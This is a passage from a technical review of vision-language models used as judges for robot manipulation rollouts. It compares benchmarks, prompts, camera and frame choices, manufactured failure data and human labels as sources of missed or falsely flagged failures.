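However, the prompt came close to naming some of the faults in the test videos. One of its two sample answers described a robot moving a cup so fast that water splashed out, and one test video shows a robot spilling orange juice on its way to a glass. The other sample answer described a gripper dragging a pot while reaching for a carrot, and another video shows a robot pushing a pot of eggs along the table.

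A judge that only repeats the annotators' list finds no new failures, so the criticisms outside that list matter most here. Guan and colleagues counted the valid ones towards precision but did not report how many there were.

GPT-4V may have found quite a few faults that the researchers hadn't listed. About 163 of its 262 criticisms were valid, and the recall figures are consistent with a list of 121 faults, of which it mentioned 84. If that reading is right, dozens of valid criticisms either repeated a listed fault or raised a new one, but the published results don't show how many did each. The phrase "almost all" suggests that a few complaints about the acceptable videos may also have been justified. If so, the model found faults in performances that the researchers had filmed as good examples. The study doesn't describe any of these unlisted faults, which would be its most interesting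 results.

### Newer models

Pu and colleagues more recently tested judges that must watch for hazards in general. They used Gemini 3 Pro to survey the sources of danger in a home and added cases from hospital injury records. They produced the videos with a video-generation model and a simulator. The judges examined each video in two-second windows and answered "Safe" or gave the time of a hazard.

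GPT-5.1 raised an alarm in 75% of the videos and Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%. But some of these alarms came before the robot had visibly started towards the danger, in 38% of all videos for GPT-5.1 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.1. Pu and colleagues call this over-reaction and consider the models with such rates impractical for industrial use.

Every video in this benchmark contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't supply the false-alarm rate that the base-rate formula needs. Some early alarms may also have been reasonable, since a scene can look dangerous before anything moves. But the scoring depends only on when an alarm comes, so an alarm at the right time about the wrong thing still counts. The results suggest that the 2025 models still flagged too much, as the 2024 models had. Much stronger models have since replaced both models.

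Qi and colleagues studied how well a model can explain a failure in its own words. Their system, ARMOR, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It gives a yes-or-no verdict and a written explanation. Verdicts are easy to collect from system logs, but a person has to write the explanations, so the training set has many verdicts and few explanations.

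ARMOR answers in rounds. In each round it receives the video together with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. It runs several such chains side by side and keeps the answer with the lowest value of

C = H(verdict) + λ·H(explanation)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is among possible outputs, and λ sets the weight of the explanation. A confident answer can still be wrong, but on one of the simulated test sets three rounds of revision raised the average score for explanations from 0.48 to 0.72.

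That score comes from a language model that compares each explanation with the reference explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Failures | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with three examples | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench-Fail | induced, simulated | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Maniskill-Fail | induced, simulated | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Sparrow-Fail | real warehouse | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
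| ARMBench | real warehouse | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The warehouse results are more relevant because nobody staged those failures. On ARMBench, a general model given three worked examples performed almost as well as ARMOR. Part of ARMOR's lead may therefore come from learning which failures occur in these warehouses and how the annotators describe them.

An example on Qi and colleagues' conference poster shows what an open explanation can add. A robot moved a book from one bin to another, and an earlier specialist model labelled the result "Grasp Failure". ARMOR's first explanation described a collision, which later rounds dropped. By the third round, the explanation was that the robot had picked up the book but the cover had fallen off, which hardly anyone would have put on a list of failure types. In another example on the poster, about picking up a hockey stick, the second-round explanation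 stated both that the robot had succeeded and that it had failed to close its gripper.

The model still had to answer a closed question about the book, whether the robot had transported it successfully. It had also trained on human explanations of warehouse failures. So the example shows that a model can describe a failure more precisely than a fixed label can, but not that it would mention a damaged book if asked only whether the book had arrived.

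### Finding types of failure in large sets of rollouts

An open-ended question may work better on a thousand rollouts than on one. A false criticism of a single video is hard to tell from a true one, but if a model makes similar criticisms of forty rollouts, a person can watch a few of them and decide whether the pattern is real.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, built such a system without giving it any categories. For each failure, a program works backwards and forwards from the moment of failure, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these frames, the task and the robot's plan of action, and explains the failure. A second model, o4-mini, sorts all the explanations into types. It does this several times, with differently worded prompts, and merges the results. Finally,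 it assigns each failure to the types that fit and sets aside failures that fit none, which may be rare or new.

They tested it on 100 simulated and 30 real recordings of kitchen tasks that experts had already explained. A language model compared the explanations and judged that Gemini's matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. The merged list of types covered all eight that the experts had defined, whereas single attempts covered 90% on average. Gemini also scored higher than a specialist model on the real recordings, 55% to 47%, under that model's own scoring method. This agrees with Navasardyan and colleagues' finding for closed questions and supports the idea that broad human knowledge helps.

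Recovering eight known types shows that the method works, but it is not a discovery. Gupta and colleagues came closer to a discovery with a robot that navigated simulated office buildings. From the robot's collisions, the system derived types such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Some matched causes that researchers had earlier identified by hand, and others were new to that list. Nobody checked each explanation, but indirect evidence suggests that the types were real. After Gupta's team collected 40,000 extra training samples in the kinds of places the types described, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the environment reduced it only to 34%.

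A large limitation of the system here is that it finds types of failure only among known failures, which an oracle must first identify. Every recording it received was already known to be a failure, with the moment of failure marked. It would never have received the rollout in which the closing drawer swept in the bowl, because the success predicate had marked that rollout a success.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a design that avoids this, though for AI agents that operate computer software and not for robots. A language model summarised 2,981 recorded attempts (701 passed and 2,280 failed) without being given the results or a list of categories. A model then looked for recurring behaviour in mixed batches of the summaries, and the researchers ended up with 15 patterns. In one, the agent abandons the program's ordinary interface for a command line or another tool. This occurred in 38%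 of the failed attempts and 19% of the passed ones.

Someone could apply the same procedure to robots and look closely at the passed rollouts that show a pattern common among failures. It would still miss some important events, because the later stages can't recover anything the first summary leaves out, and a search for recurring behaviour tends to miss an accident that happened once. A robot's video is also harder to summarise than an agent's log, which includes the agent's actions and written responses.

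In RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues rely on people to watch the rollouts. A language model then writes a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, based mainly on the evaluators' preferences and written comments. It cites particular rollouts so that a researcher can check its claims. A vision-language model classifies the task and the scene, using only the opening images. The reports can contain failures that nobody specified, but only because an evaluator saw them and wrote them down.

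Once a model has found a type of failure, the developer can name it in the next prompt. Gupta and colleagues tried this with a model that monitored recordings for danger as they played. Adding the discovered types to the prompt raised the model's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, from 54 to 71 on dashcam videos of car crashes and from 70 to 78 on crash videos from another source. For the office robot, F1 rose from 67 to 77 in the familiar building and from 41 to 50 in a new one. An open question may therefore be most useful for working out which closed questions to ask next.

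## Whether the judge can see the failure

A model may correctly state that a robot should hand over scissors handle first and still misidentify which way the scissors are pointing. Its answers to both open and closed questions depend on what it can detect in the frames.

### Accuracy on finished attempts

FailBench covers the widest range of robots and tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. Each collection had to include its own record of which attempts succeeded, so the labels don't depend on the researchers' reading of the videos. They drew 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes from household chores, bin picking, cable clipping, assembly and other tasks. Each detector received the instruction and the video, or 32 evenly spaced frames if it didn't accept video.

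The best detector was Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from 2025. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.77 over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. Google's open model Gemma 4 came second with 0.75, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69.

The averages combine sources with very different scores. On 60 recordings that include staged mistakes, such as a badly placed grasp, Gemma scored 0.95. On 124 clips of people remotely controlling an arm to fit parts into a task board or remove them, the 13 detectors averaged 0.52 and none scored above 0.60. With so few clips, chance could move a score by about 0.09 in either direction, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Gemma scored only slightly higher, 0.61, in a later run on the same clips.

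Navasardyan and colleagues think the difficulty is in judging contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks almost the same as a seated one. They reviewed some of the errors and found that detectors usually noticed when the robot had taken the wrong object, but often missed a slipping grasp or a gripper that had closed on nothing. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly because the team did not label the clips by the kind of evidence each one required. They point out that the assembly clips may also require knowledge of that particular board.

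A developer's judge would probably do worse in ordinary use, because it also has to grade borderline rollouts, many of which the benchmark leaves out. The researchers excluded middle grades such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress". They also inspected about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced any whose label seemed wrong or ambiguous.

### How judges treat doubtful evidence

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning traces Gemma writes before it answers. They followed no fixed protocol and read traces for only a small share of the errors, so the traces provide examples but not rates.

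In many of the examples, the model identified the doubtful point and then passed the attempt anyway. One trace about a failed stacking attempt ended: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another attempt, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's trace raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at its edge, but Gemma reported success without answering it.

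Gemma also described things that had not happened. In one kitchen recording, the robot drops an apple after about a minute and the bowl stays empty until the end, but the trace describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another case, some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera angle. Two other views in the same input showed them on the table, but Gemma still reported success.

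The researchers found that reasoning traces averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. They conclude that more reasoning effort does not correct the tendency to approve. But a hard clip may cause both a longer trace and a wrong answer, so this comparison can't show what would happen if the model reasoned for longer about the same clip.

They also describe the tendency to approve as systematic. Other figures in their study support this for Gemini 3 Flash but not for Gemma. One of the detectors that answered "failure" to almost everything made about 980 errors, nearly all of them on successful attempts. Suppose that another detector passes m failures and rejects a successes. The two detectors' shared errors, as a fraction of all the errors that either makes, are then roughly

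a / (980 + m)

and the second detector's balanced accuracy over all attempts is

1 − ½ ( m / 1,176 + a / 1,021 )

The study reports both quantities, which is enough to estimate m and a. Gemini appears to have passed about 430 failures and rejected about 155 successes. Gemma appears to have passed about 190 failures and rejected about 330 successes. The traces may explain why Gemma passed some failures, but most of its mistakes seem to have been rejecting successes.

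Saurabh and colleagues also found that two models given the same prompt can err in opposite directions. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes, from the four tasks that Valle and colleagues had graded. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 92% of the failures but rejected 47% of the successful runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 52% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successful runs.

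Both models did worst when the robot had to move one object near another. GPT-4.1 rejected about three quarters of the good runs on this task, and Gemini passed 57% of the bad ones. Some of these errors may not be failures of vision, because the prompt gave no distance for "near".

In the failures that the models wrongly passed, the robot often almost placed the object, or went through the expected motion without completing part of the task. Sometimes it handled the wrong object, such as when it put a Coca-Cola can in the basket although the instruction called for the Pepsi can. Navasardyan and colleagues found that wrong objects were mostly easy for their detectors to catch. The two cans have the same shape and differ only in their printed design, which may explain why they were harder to tell apart.

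The models' mistakes in grading quality are more relevant to unsafe successes. They overlooked hesitation, unstable grips and slight collisions, and sometimes judged a run by its final state, ignoring events in the middle. They also tended to grade a run too highly if the robot dropped or hit something near the end. A judge that makes these mistakes would probably miss the swept-in bowl. Neither model gave the exact grade in more than 48% of cases on any task, although the prompt included the grading rules.

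### Familiar robots and newer models

Judges can do much better than this under favourable conditions. Chen tested RoboJev, his fine-tuned judge, on 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the judge's training data. RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% overall and 92.5% on the 80 recordings of two tasks withheld from its robot-specific training. Chen had examined the test sets while developing the judge, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

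On 459 recordings from robots and laboratories outside its training data, RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, close to the best result in FailBench. Chen also tested recent general models on the same recordings.

| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm | Other robots and laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
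| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev also received the last frame from any other cameras, so the comparison favours it. Even so, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both beat it on the two withheld tasks, each scoring 96.3%.

The SO-101 results suggest that general models have improved a good deal. The recordings come from ArmnetBench, a collection that FailBench also draws on. On FailBench's selection from it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78, with more frames than the newer models had. But FailBench uses only the policy that succeeded most often, and that policy's failures may look more like successes than those of the weaker policies in Chen's test.

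There is no sign of a similar gain in the other laboratories. FailBench includes 120 clips that seem to come from the same release as Chen's 459, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on them. Again, the selections of clips differ, and Chen's general models received only four frames, one from the start, one from the end and two from in between. In a 30-second attempt, the frames are ten seconds apart, long enough for a robot to drop an object and pick it up again. These scores may understate what the newer models could do with a full video.

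Earlier frames matter even when the question is only about the outcome. When RoboJev received only the final frames, its AUROC on the unfamiliar robots and laboratories fell from 0.890 to 0.776.

Chen also collected 200 publicly posted videos and asked one person to label them. That person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, about a third, so accuracy could be measured only on the other 135. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 94.1% of those and RoboJev on 93.3%.

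### Hazards named in the prompt

A judge can be right about the outcome of a task and still miss harm along the way. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether models recognise harm when the prompt describes it. They placed a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book in the way of a simulated robot, then ran a policy that had no instruction to avoid them. They took 500 single moments from the recordings, and half of those moments showed a violation.

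Eleven models judged each moment from two camera views, one facing the scene and one from the robot's wrist. The prompt left very little about the failures unspecified. It listed the objects the robot had to avoid and the forbidden effects, including contact, tilting, toppling and spilling. It also defined a bottle lying on its side as a failure even after the robot had moved away.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robotics, had the best overall accuracy. It caught 56.4% of the failures and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe moments. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8% and wrongly flagged 8.8%. Four open models caught fewer than 2% of the failures. Another open model caught 85.6% but also flagged 64% of the safe moments.

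Seeing more of the action didn't help the models. In a second test, they received sequences of ten frames and had to flag the sequences that contained a violation. Gemini caught 37.6% of them and GPT-5.5 caught 36.0%. This test is harder in one respect, because the violation may appear in only one of the ten frames.

Tabbara and colleagues do not report contact and toppling separately, so the misses are hard to interpret. A gripper that brushes a milk carton may look the same as one that passes just in front of it, but a wine bottle on its side is easy to see. If most of the misses were light touches, the models may be fairly good at noticing fallen bottles. But some models had trouble with simple facts about the scene. GPT-5.5 correctly identified what the gripper was holding, if anything, in 46% of moments, and the object nearest to it in 52%. Gemini did so in about 74% and 73%.

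A judge that watches a rollout as it happens could in principle prevent harm. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, using recordings of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. Three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, classified the current situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers varied how many past frames the models saw, and in half of the tests they added readings of the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles.

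No combination found more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe frames. The labels were based mostly on measured distances, such as less than 35 centimetres from an obstacle for one robot, but the prompt referred only to "extreme proximity". The models may therefore have detected the obstacle but not classified it as close enough to be unsafe.

Their warnings look better at first. Two settings of one model answered "potentially unsafe" at some point before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. But a warning is useful only if it leaves the robot time to stop and still refers to the danger at hand. Farooq and colleagues express this as

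t_react + t_brake + t_margin ≤ lead time ≤ t_react + t_brake + t_margin + A

where the lead time runs from the warning to the unsafe event, t_margin is a safety margin, and A is the extra time allowed. Even with A at five seconds, no setting gave a usefully timed warning for more than 19 events, and most warnings came too early. The count of 84 doesn't penalise needless warnings, so a model that warned constantly would do even better on it. Pu and colleagues found early alarms in larger models too. But the models in this study are small and fairly old, and the robots were navigating, so the results are weak evidence about judging a manipulation rollout after it ends.

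### Invisible, small and ignored failures

Judges miss failures for at least three reasons, which have different remedies and affect different unlisted failures.

Some failures, such as a brief spike in force, leave no trace in the images, so a judge that has only video can't detect them, however it is prompted. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but the detectors received neither, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much those recordings would help.

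The camera angle can also hide a failure. In some recordings that Tabbara and colleagues describe, the arm and an obstacle overlap in the image, and without depth information nobody can tell whether they are touching. A second camera might settle it, although the grapes case shows that a model may not reconcile two views.

Other failures are visible but small or brief, such as a peg that is not quite seated, a gripper that has closed on air, or a cup that has moved a few millimetres. Failures of this kind that nobody specified might include a chipped rim, a pinched cable or a single drip on a tablecloth. More frames and closer cameras should help the judge see them.

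Navasardyan and colleagues tried to help the judge see the failure by cropping the images. Without being told the outcome, one copy of Gemini 3 Flash looked at four frames and the instruction and drew a box around the area that would decide it. A second copy then judged the recording with each fixed camera's image cropped to that box. Average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source with a wide view and by 2.3 on the assembly clips, but it fell on three of the 13 sources.

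In a variant with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked nearly as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image removed most of the gain. The main benefit of cropping therefore seems to be that it removes distractions.

Cropping is a problem for finding unlisted failures, because the model chooses the box to cover what will decide the task. If the robot has to put a bowl in a drawer, the box will contain the bowl and the drawer, but not a mug that the robot's elbow pushes off the far end of the table. Cropping may therefore improve answers to the closed question by removing what we would use an open question to find. A judge could instead examine every part of the scene, but that would take more computation and give it more chances to report something false.

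A third group of failures is clearly visible, but the judge misses them. The apple is missing from the bowl in every later frame. In another FailBench recording, a bowl sits upside down throughout, so the robot can't put anything in it, but the judge still passes the attempt. Toppled bottles also belong in this group if the models in the test by Tabbara and colleagues missed any.

Many of the unlisted failures that matter in a home are probably large enough to see, such as a dropped bowl, a vegetable that falls out of the pan or a pair of scissors held the wrong way round. Better cameras would do little to help a judge catch them. Asking an open question might help, because it directs the judge's attention to the whole performance, whereas a judge asked only whether the robot succeeded may answer from the approach or the final frame.

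### False criticism and undue approval

Guan and colleagues' open question led GPT-4V to criticise almost everything. Closed questions have more often led judges to make the opposite error and approve failed attempts. The table gives the shares of bad and good examples that each model flagged. The FailBench rows are the estimates from above.

| Study | Model | Question | Bad examples flagged | Good examples flagged |
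|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4V | open | 93% | 94% |
| Guan and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | open | 43% | 28% |
| Saurabh and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | closed | 92% | 47% |
| Saurabh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 52% | 21% |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | closed | about 63% | about 15% |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemma 4 | closed | about 84% | about 32% |
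| Tabbara and colleagues | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | closed, hazard named | 56% | 5% |
| Tabbara and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | closed, hazard named | 53% | 9% |

The question put to the judge might matter because a request for faults suggests that there are some to find, and a judge that has to produce criticism may invent it. Asking whether the robot completed the task lets the judge answer yes once the scene looks roughly right.

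But the choice of model seems to matter at least as much. Given the same open question, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision missed most faults, while GPT-4V found faults everywhere. GPT-4.1 rejected nearly half of the good runs when given a closed question. The studies also differ in their data, which range from staged videos of people with a grabber to single moments from a simulator. To isolate the effect of the question, a study would have to ask the same model both questions about the same videos.

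The two errors also have different consequences. A person who watches a flagged rollout can dismiss a false criticism in a minute or so. If the judge approves a bad rollout, probably nobody will watch it.

How well a closed-question score predicts open-question performance therefore depends on why the judge misses things. For small details, such as whether a peg is seated, a low closed-question score is close to an upper limit on open-question performance, and any correct criticism would be hard to tell from a guess.

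When a failure is in plain view, a low score may understate what the judge can detect. Gemma noticed that the toy might only be at the edge of the drawer, but it had to give a verdict and chose success. An open question would have let it report that possibility without deciding. It might also have reported similar doubts about many good rollouts, and the score from the closed question doesn't measure how many.

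A high score can be misleading as well, because it covers only the outcome, and the swept-in bowl has a good one.

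## Whether judges inherit their makers' blind spots

A judge could perceive a scene perfectly and still miss a failure if nothing in its training or setup prepared it to look for that kind. People choose the examples it trains on, the question it answers, the cameras and frames it sees, and the labels that define a failure. If none of them imagined a robot sweeping a bowl into a drawer, no example shows it, no prompt mentions it, and the camera may point elsewhere.

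The people who build a judge often also build the test for it. If they share a blind spot with the judge, the test won't reveal it, so a judge can score very well even if it only applies its makers' expectations faster than they could.

A judge could inherit blind spots from at least five sources: failures manufactured for its training, the prompt, the cameras and frames, human labels, and pretraining it shares with the policy. General pretraining on a very large body of text and images could also protect the judge, because that material comes from far more people than one design team.

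### Failures made to order

Most robot recordings show successes, so developers who want to train a failure detector often manufacture failures. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) lists seven kinds of failure found in existing datasets and policy rollouts. The gripper may fail to close, lose its grip, reach the wrong position, rotate wrongly or not rotate at all, and the robot may do the steps out of order or handle the wrong object. A program then alters a successful simulated trajectory at one of its key poses to cause one of these failures. To make an object slip, for example, it opens the gripper shortly after the grasp. The team produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks and used them to fine-tune a vision-language model, also called AHA.

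The program relies on the simulator's success check to find changes that make the task fail. A change that knocks over a cup but leaves the final state correct would presumably not become a failure example. AHA may therefore inherit the gaps in the success check as well as those in the list.

*Guardian* also creates failures from successful runs. In simulation, it changes one step of the trajectory, for instance by leaving the gripper open or sending it to the wrong object. It can't change the movement in a real recording, so it alters the instruction or replaces the final picture with the first one, which makes the robot seem to have done nothing. *I-FailSense* uses only mismatched instructions. For example, a recording of a robot lifting a red block becomes a failure when it is paired with an instruction to lift the blue one. The robot moves competently in these recordings, so the detector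 gets no examples of fumbling.

Guardian's developers checked whether their manufactured failures resemble real ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each by hand, and found a similar mix of types. This is good evidence that their list of failure types isn't arbitrary. But the check covers only one policy and only runs that failed the task, so it leaves out runs that completed the task unsafely.

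### Unfamiliar robots and unfamiliar failures

AHA got 70% of its yes-or-no verdicts right on ten simulated tasks absent from its training, and 64% on recordings of a real robot arm, where GPT-4o with five worked examples got 57%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

Guardian judged 77% to 86% of single steps correctly on three real-world benchmarks it had not trained on, and GPT-4o judged 77% to 80% correctly. The mix of training examples mattered a good deal. Training Guardian's base model on simulated failures alone raised its accuracy on new simulated tasks from 65% to 82%, but lowered its accuracy on RoboVQA, one of the real-world benchmarks, from 75% to 66%. Adding examples from real recordings raised its RoboVQA accuracy to 85%.

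These tests change the robot, the scene or the task, but mostly keep familiar kinds of failure. A test that leaves a kind of failure out of training would be more relevant to unlisted failures, and I-FailSense comes closest to one. I-FailSense trained its detector only on mismatched instructions, then tested it on 400 simulated failures generated with AHA's method, about 85% of which were control errors such as missed grasps. The detector flagged 89% of the 400. AHA, which was trained on such errors, reported 70% on its own test set.

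All 400 examples are failures, though, so a detector that always answered "failure" would score 100%. On a set of real recordings, the same detector, without retraining, wrongly flagged 68% of the successes, and the published scores imply that it flagged about 92% of the failures. If it flagged examples from the unfamiliar simulator just as readily, it may have flagged many of the 400 without recognising what went wrong in them. The developers could check this by testing it on successes from the same simulator.

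A stricter experiment would train a detector on six of AHA's seven kinds of failure and test it on the seventh, along with an equal number of successes. This would measure how much the detector depends on having seen the kind of failure it has to find, although somebody would still have thought of the withheld kind.

### How a constant answer earns 81%

An unbalanced test can hide the same problem. The developers of RoboFAC-7B, another fine-tuned detector, reported an accuracy of 80.6% on 960 failures and 244 successes. Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same dataset. It called all 30 failures "failure", but it also called 28 of the 30 successes "failure". With those rates, its expected accuracy on the original test is

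(960 / 1,204) × (30 / 30) + (244 / 1,204) × (2 / 30) = 0.797 + 0.014 = 0.811

A program that always printed "failure" would score 79.7%, so the detector can score about 81% while recognising almost no successes. On the balanced set, RoboFAC-7B has a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

ViFailback-8B did learn to tell some successes from failures. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that it judged 98.2% of 500 recordings correctly. Since 445 of those recordings show failures, answering "failure" every time would score 89%. The detector made only nine errors, so it accepted at least 46 of the 55 successes. On the recordings in FailBench, which come from other groups, it answered "failure" almost every time. About 87% of the recordings that Zeng and colleagues collected were failures, which may have trained the detector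 to answer "failure" whenever a scene looked unfamiliar.

### Specialists against their base models

Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialist detectors with the general models that their developers had fine-tuned to make them. Each pair received the same prompt and images, so only the fine-tuning differed. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over 13 sources.

| Specialist | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
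|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense (from *I-FailSense*) | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five specialists scored below their base models, but FailSense and its base model both scored close to chance, so that comparison adds almost no evidence.

Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall, but it beat that model by 0.850 to 0.560 and by 0.742 to 0.578 on two datasets that its own developers had made. Without those two datasets, Guardian scored lower than its base model, 0.596 to 0.639.

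Fine-tuning may have tied Guardian to an input format as much as to a list of failures, so the kinds of failure may not explain this drop. Guardian was trained on pictures taken before and after each step. Of the 13 datasets, only its two home datasets consist of such pictures, and the other 11 supply video.

Whatever the cause, developers can avoid the problem by using a general model. All but the smallest of the six general models in FailBench beat every specialist. Size alone can't explain the result, because a general model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.65, higher than four specialists with 7 or 8 billion. This is the best evidence that broad pretraining keeps a judge from being limited by one team's examples.

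### The prompt and the scoring guide

A general model still has to answer a question that somebody wrote. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses GPT-4o to verify a robot's steps, with a prompt that lists the designers' checks, such as whether the gripper holds an object of the right shape. *WorldArena* (2026), which tests policies in generated video, has its judge compare the final frames with those of a reference run and, at lower priority, check whether the whole motion fits the instruction. A robot that chipped a plate along the way might pass both checks.

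Changing a judge's prompt can lower its accuracy. When Guardian's developers added a self-questioning procedure from an earlier system to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 66% on RoboVQA, though it stayed at 80% on single steps in another benchmark. They think the procedure restricted the model's own reasoning. Text shown with the frames can also shift verdicts. Zhao and Yang (2026) found this in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* when they gave three current judges false claims of progress.

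None of this directly measures how judges handle a fault that the prompt leaves out. Gupta and colleagues came closer when they improved a monitor's performance by adding discovered failure types to its prompt. The model could evidently use those descriptions, but it had not compensated for their absence on its own. Some of the improvement may have come from fewer false alarms, though.

A scoring guide can help a judge too. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its evaluation got worse when a plain success-or-failure judgement replaced the guide. A prompt is also the easiest part of a judge to correct, since a developer can rewrite it and rerun the judge on old recordings. An open question avoids the list of criteria, although its sample answers may still steer the judge.

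### Cameras and frames

Somebody also decides which moments the judge sees. Suppose that a fault is visible for d seconds and the judge receives one frame every s seconds. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

min( 1, d / s )

The judge in RoboWorld receives one frame per second, so a knock that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame. Chen's test of general models left ten seconds between frames, so a one-second event had a 10% chance. Even if the event does appear, a single frame may not be enough to recognise it.

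A judge like Guardian sees pictures from before and after each step, so the failures it can catch depend heavily on how somebody divides the task. For example, a robot might close a drawer without first putting the bowl in it. If putting the bowl in the drawer is a separate step, the picture taken after that step shows the bowl still outside, but if the whole task is one step, the last picture shows only a closed drawer.

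Guardian tested how the number of camera views affects accuracy. When the model received each picture separately, accuracy on single steps rose from 72% with one view to 83% with several. When it received them tiled into one image, accuracy rose only from 69% to 74%.

In *Robometer* (2026), a judge given whole videos picked the better of two attempts much more accurately than one given only the final frames. But the whole-video judge was also trained for such comparisons, while the other was a general model with a prompt, so the extra frames explain only part of the difference. Chen's comparison for RoboJev is better evidence that earlier frames matter, because he changed only the frames.

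Adding camera views can also make a judge less accurate. RoboWorld reports that the wrist camera made success scoring worse, and attributes this to the larger number of visual defects in generated wrist video. A second view lowered I-FailSense's accuracy by two to three points in simulation but raised it by about three on real recordings.

A developer who keeps the full recordings can correct a bad choice of frames by running the judge again on different frames, but can't change where the cameras were placed. If no camera covered the far end of the table, no later judge can detect a mug that fell there.

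### Human labels

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for checking robot policies and describe how people's verdicts repeatedly become training data for cheaper checkers. They regard these verdicts as the labels closest to the task's intended goal, but warn that people's judgments can be subjective or inconsistent.

If a labeller overlooks a fault, the recording is labelled a success, and training on it teaches the judge to accept the fault. If the recording is used in a test, a judge that notices the fault is marked wrong.

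FailBench's labels follow different rules for different sources. For one source, Navasardyan and colleagues count any rating from 2 to 9 as a success, so a poor performance can pass. For another, a single frame marked as abnormal makes the whole attempt a failure. In a third, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts, so those labels depend on the time limit. The benchmark also includes simulated LIBERO rollouts labeled by the simulator's own success predicate, which can count a rollout as a success even if the robot swept the object into place.

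Zeng and colleagues had annotators assign each failure to one of four types: a bad plan, a wrong gripper pose, a gripper wrongly open or closed, or outside interference. A large Qwen model then turned the annotators' choices into written explanations, people corrected them, and a smaller Qwen model trained on the corrected explanations. The warehouse failure in which a book lost its cover does not clearly fit any of the four types.

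Developers often treat agreement with people as proof of a judge's quality. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a fine-tuned judge matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one level on 99.2%. It could probably replace those annotators for many purposes, but agreement with them doesn't measure what they missed. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot trajectories and kept the two that agreed most as its judges. If the third model alone had noticed a real fault, its disagreement with the other two would have counted against it.

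Labels don't have to be this narrow, as the evaluators' written comments in RoboArena show. Researchers could also measure how far a judge inherits its makers' blind spots. A second group of people could review the training recordings more slowly and look for faults the first group missed. Researchers could then check whether the judge overlooks similar faults in new recordings. There appears to be no published study of this kind.

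### Pretraining shared with the policy

Many robot policies begin as vision-language models, which developers then train to produce movements. The policy and its judge may therefore have learned from much the same text and images. If both mistake a Coca-Cola can for a Pepsi can, a robot told to pick up the Pepsi will pick up the Coca-Cola, and the judge will mark the attempt as a success.

A judge can be even more closely related to the policy it checks. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the steps of a policy built from a vision-language model, but notes that one could train the policy's own model to do this.

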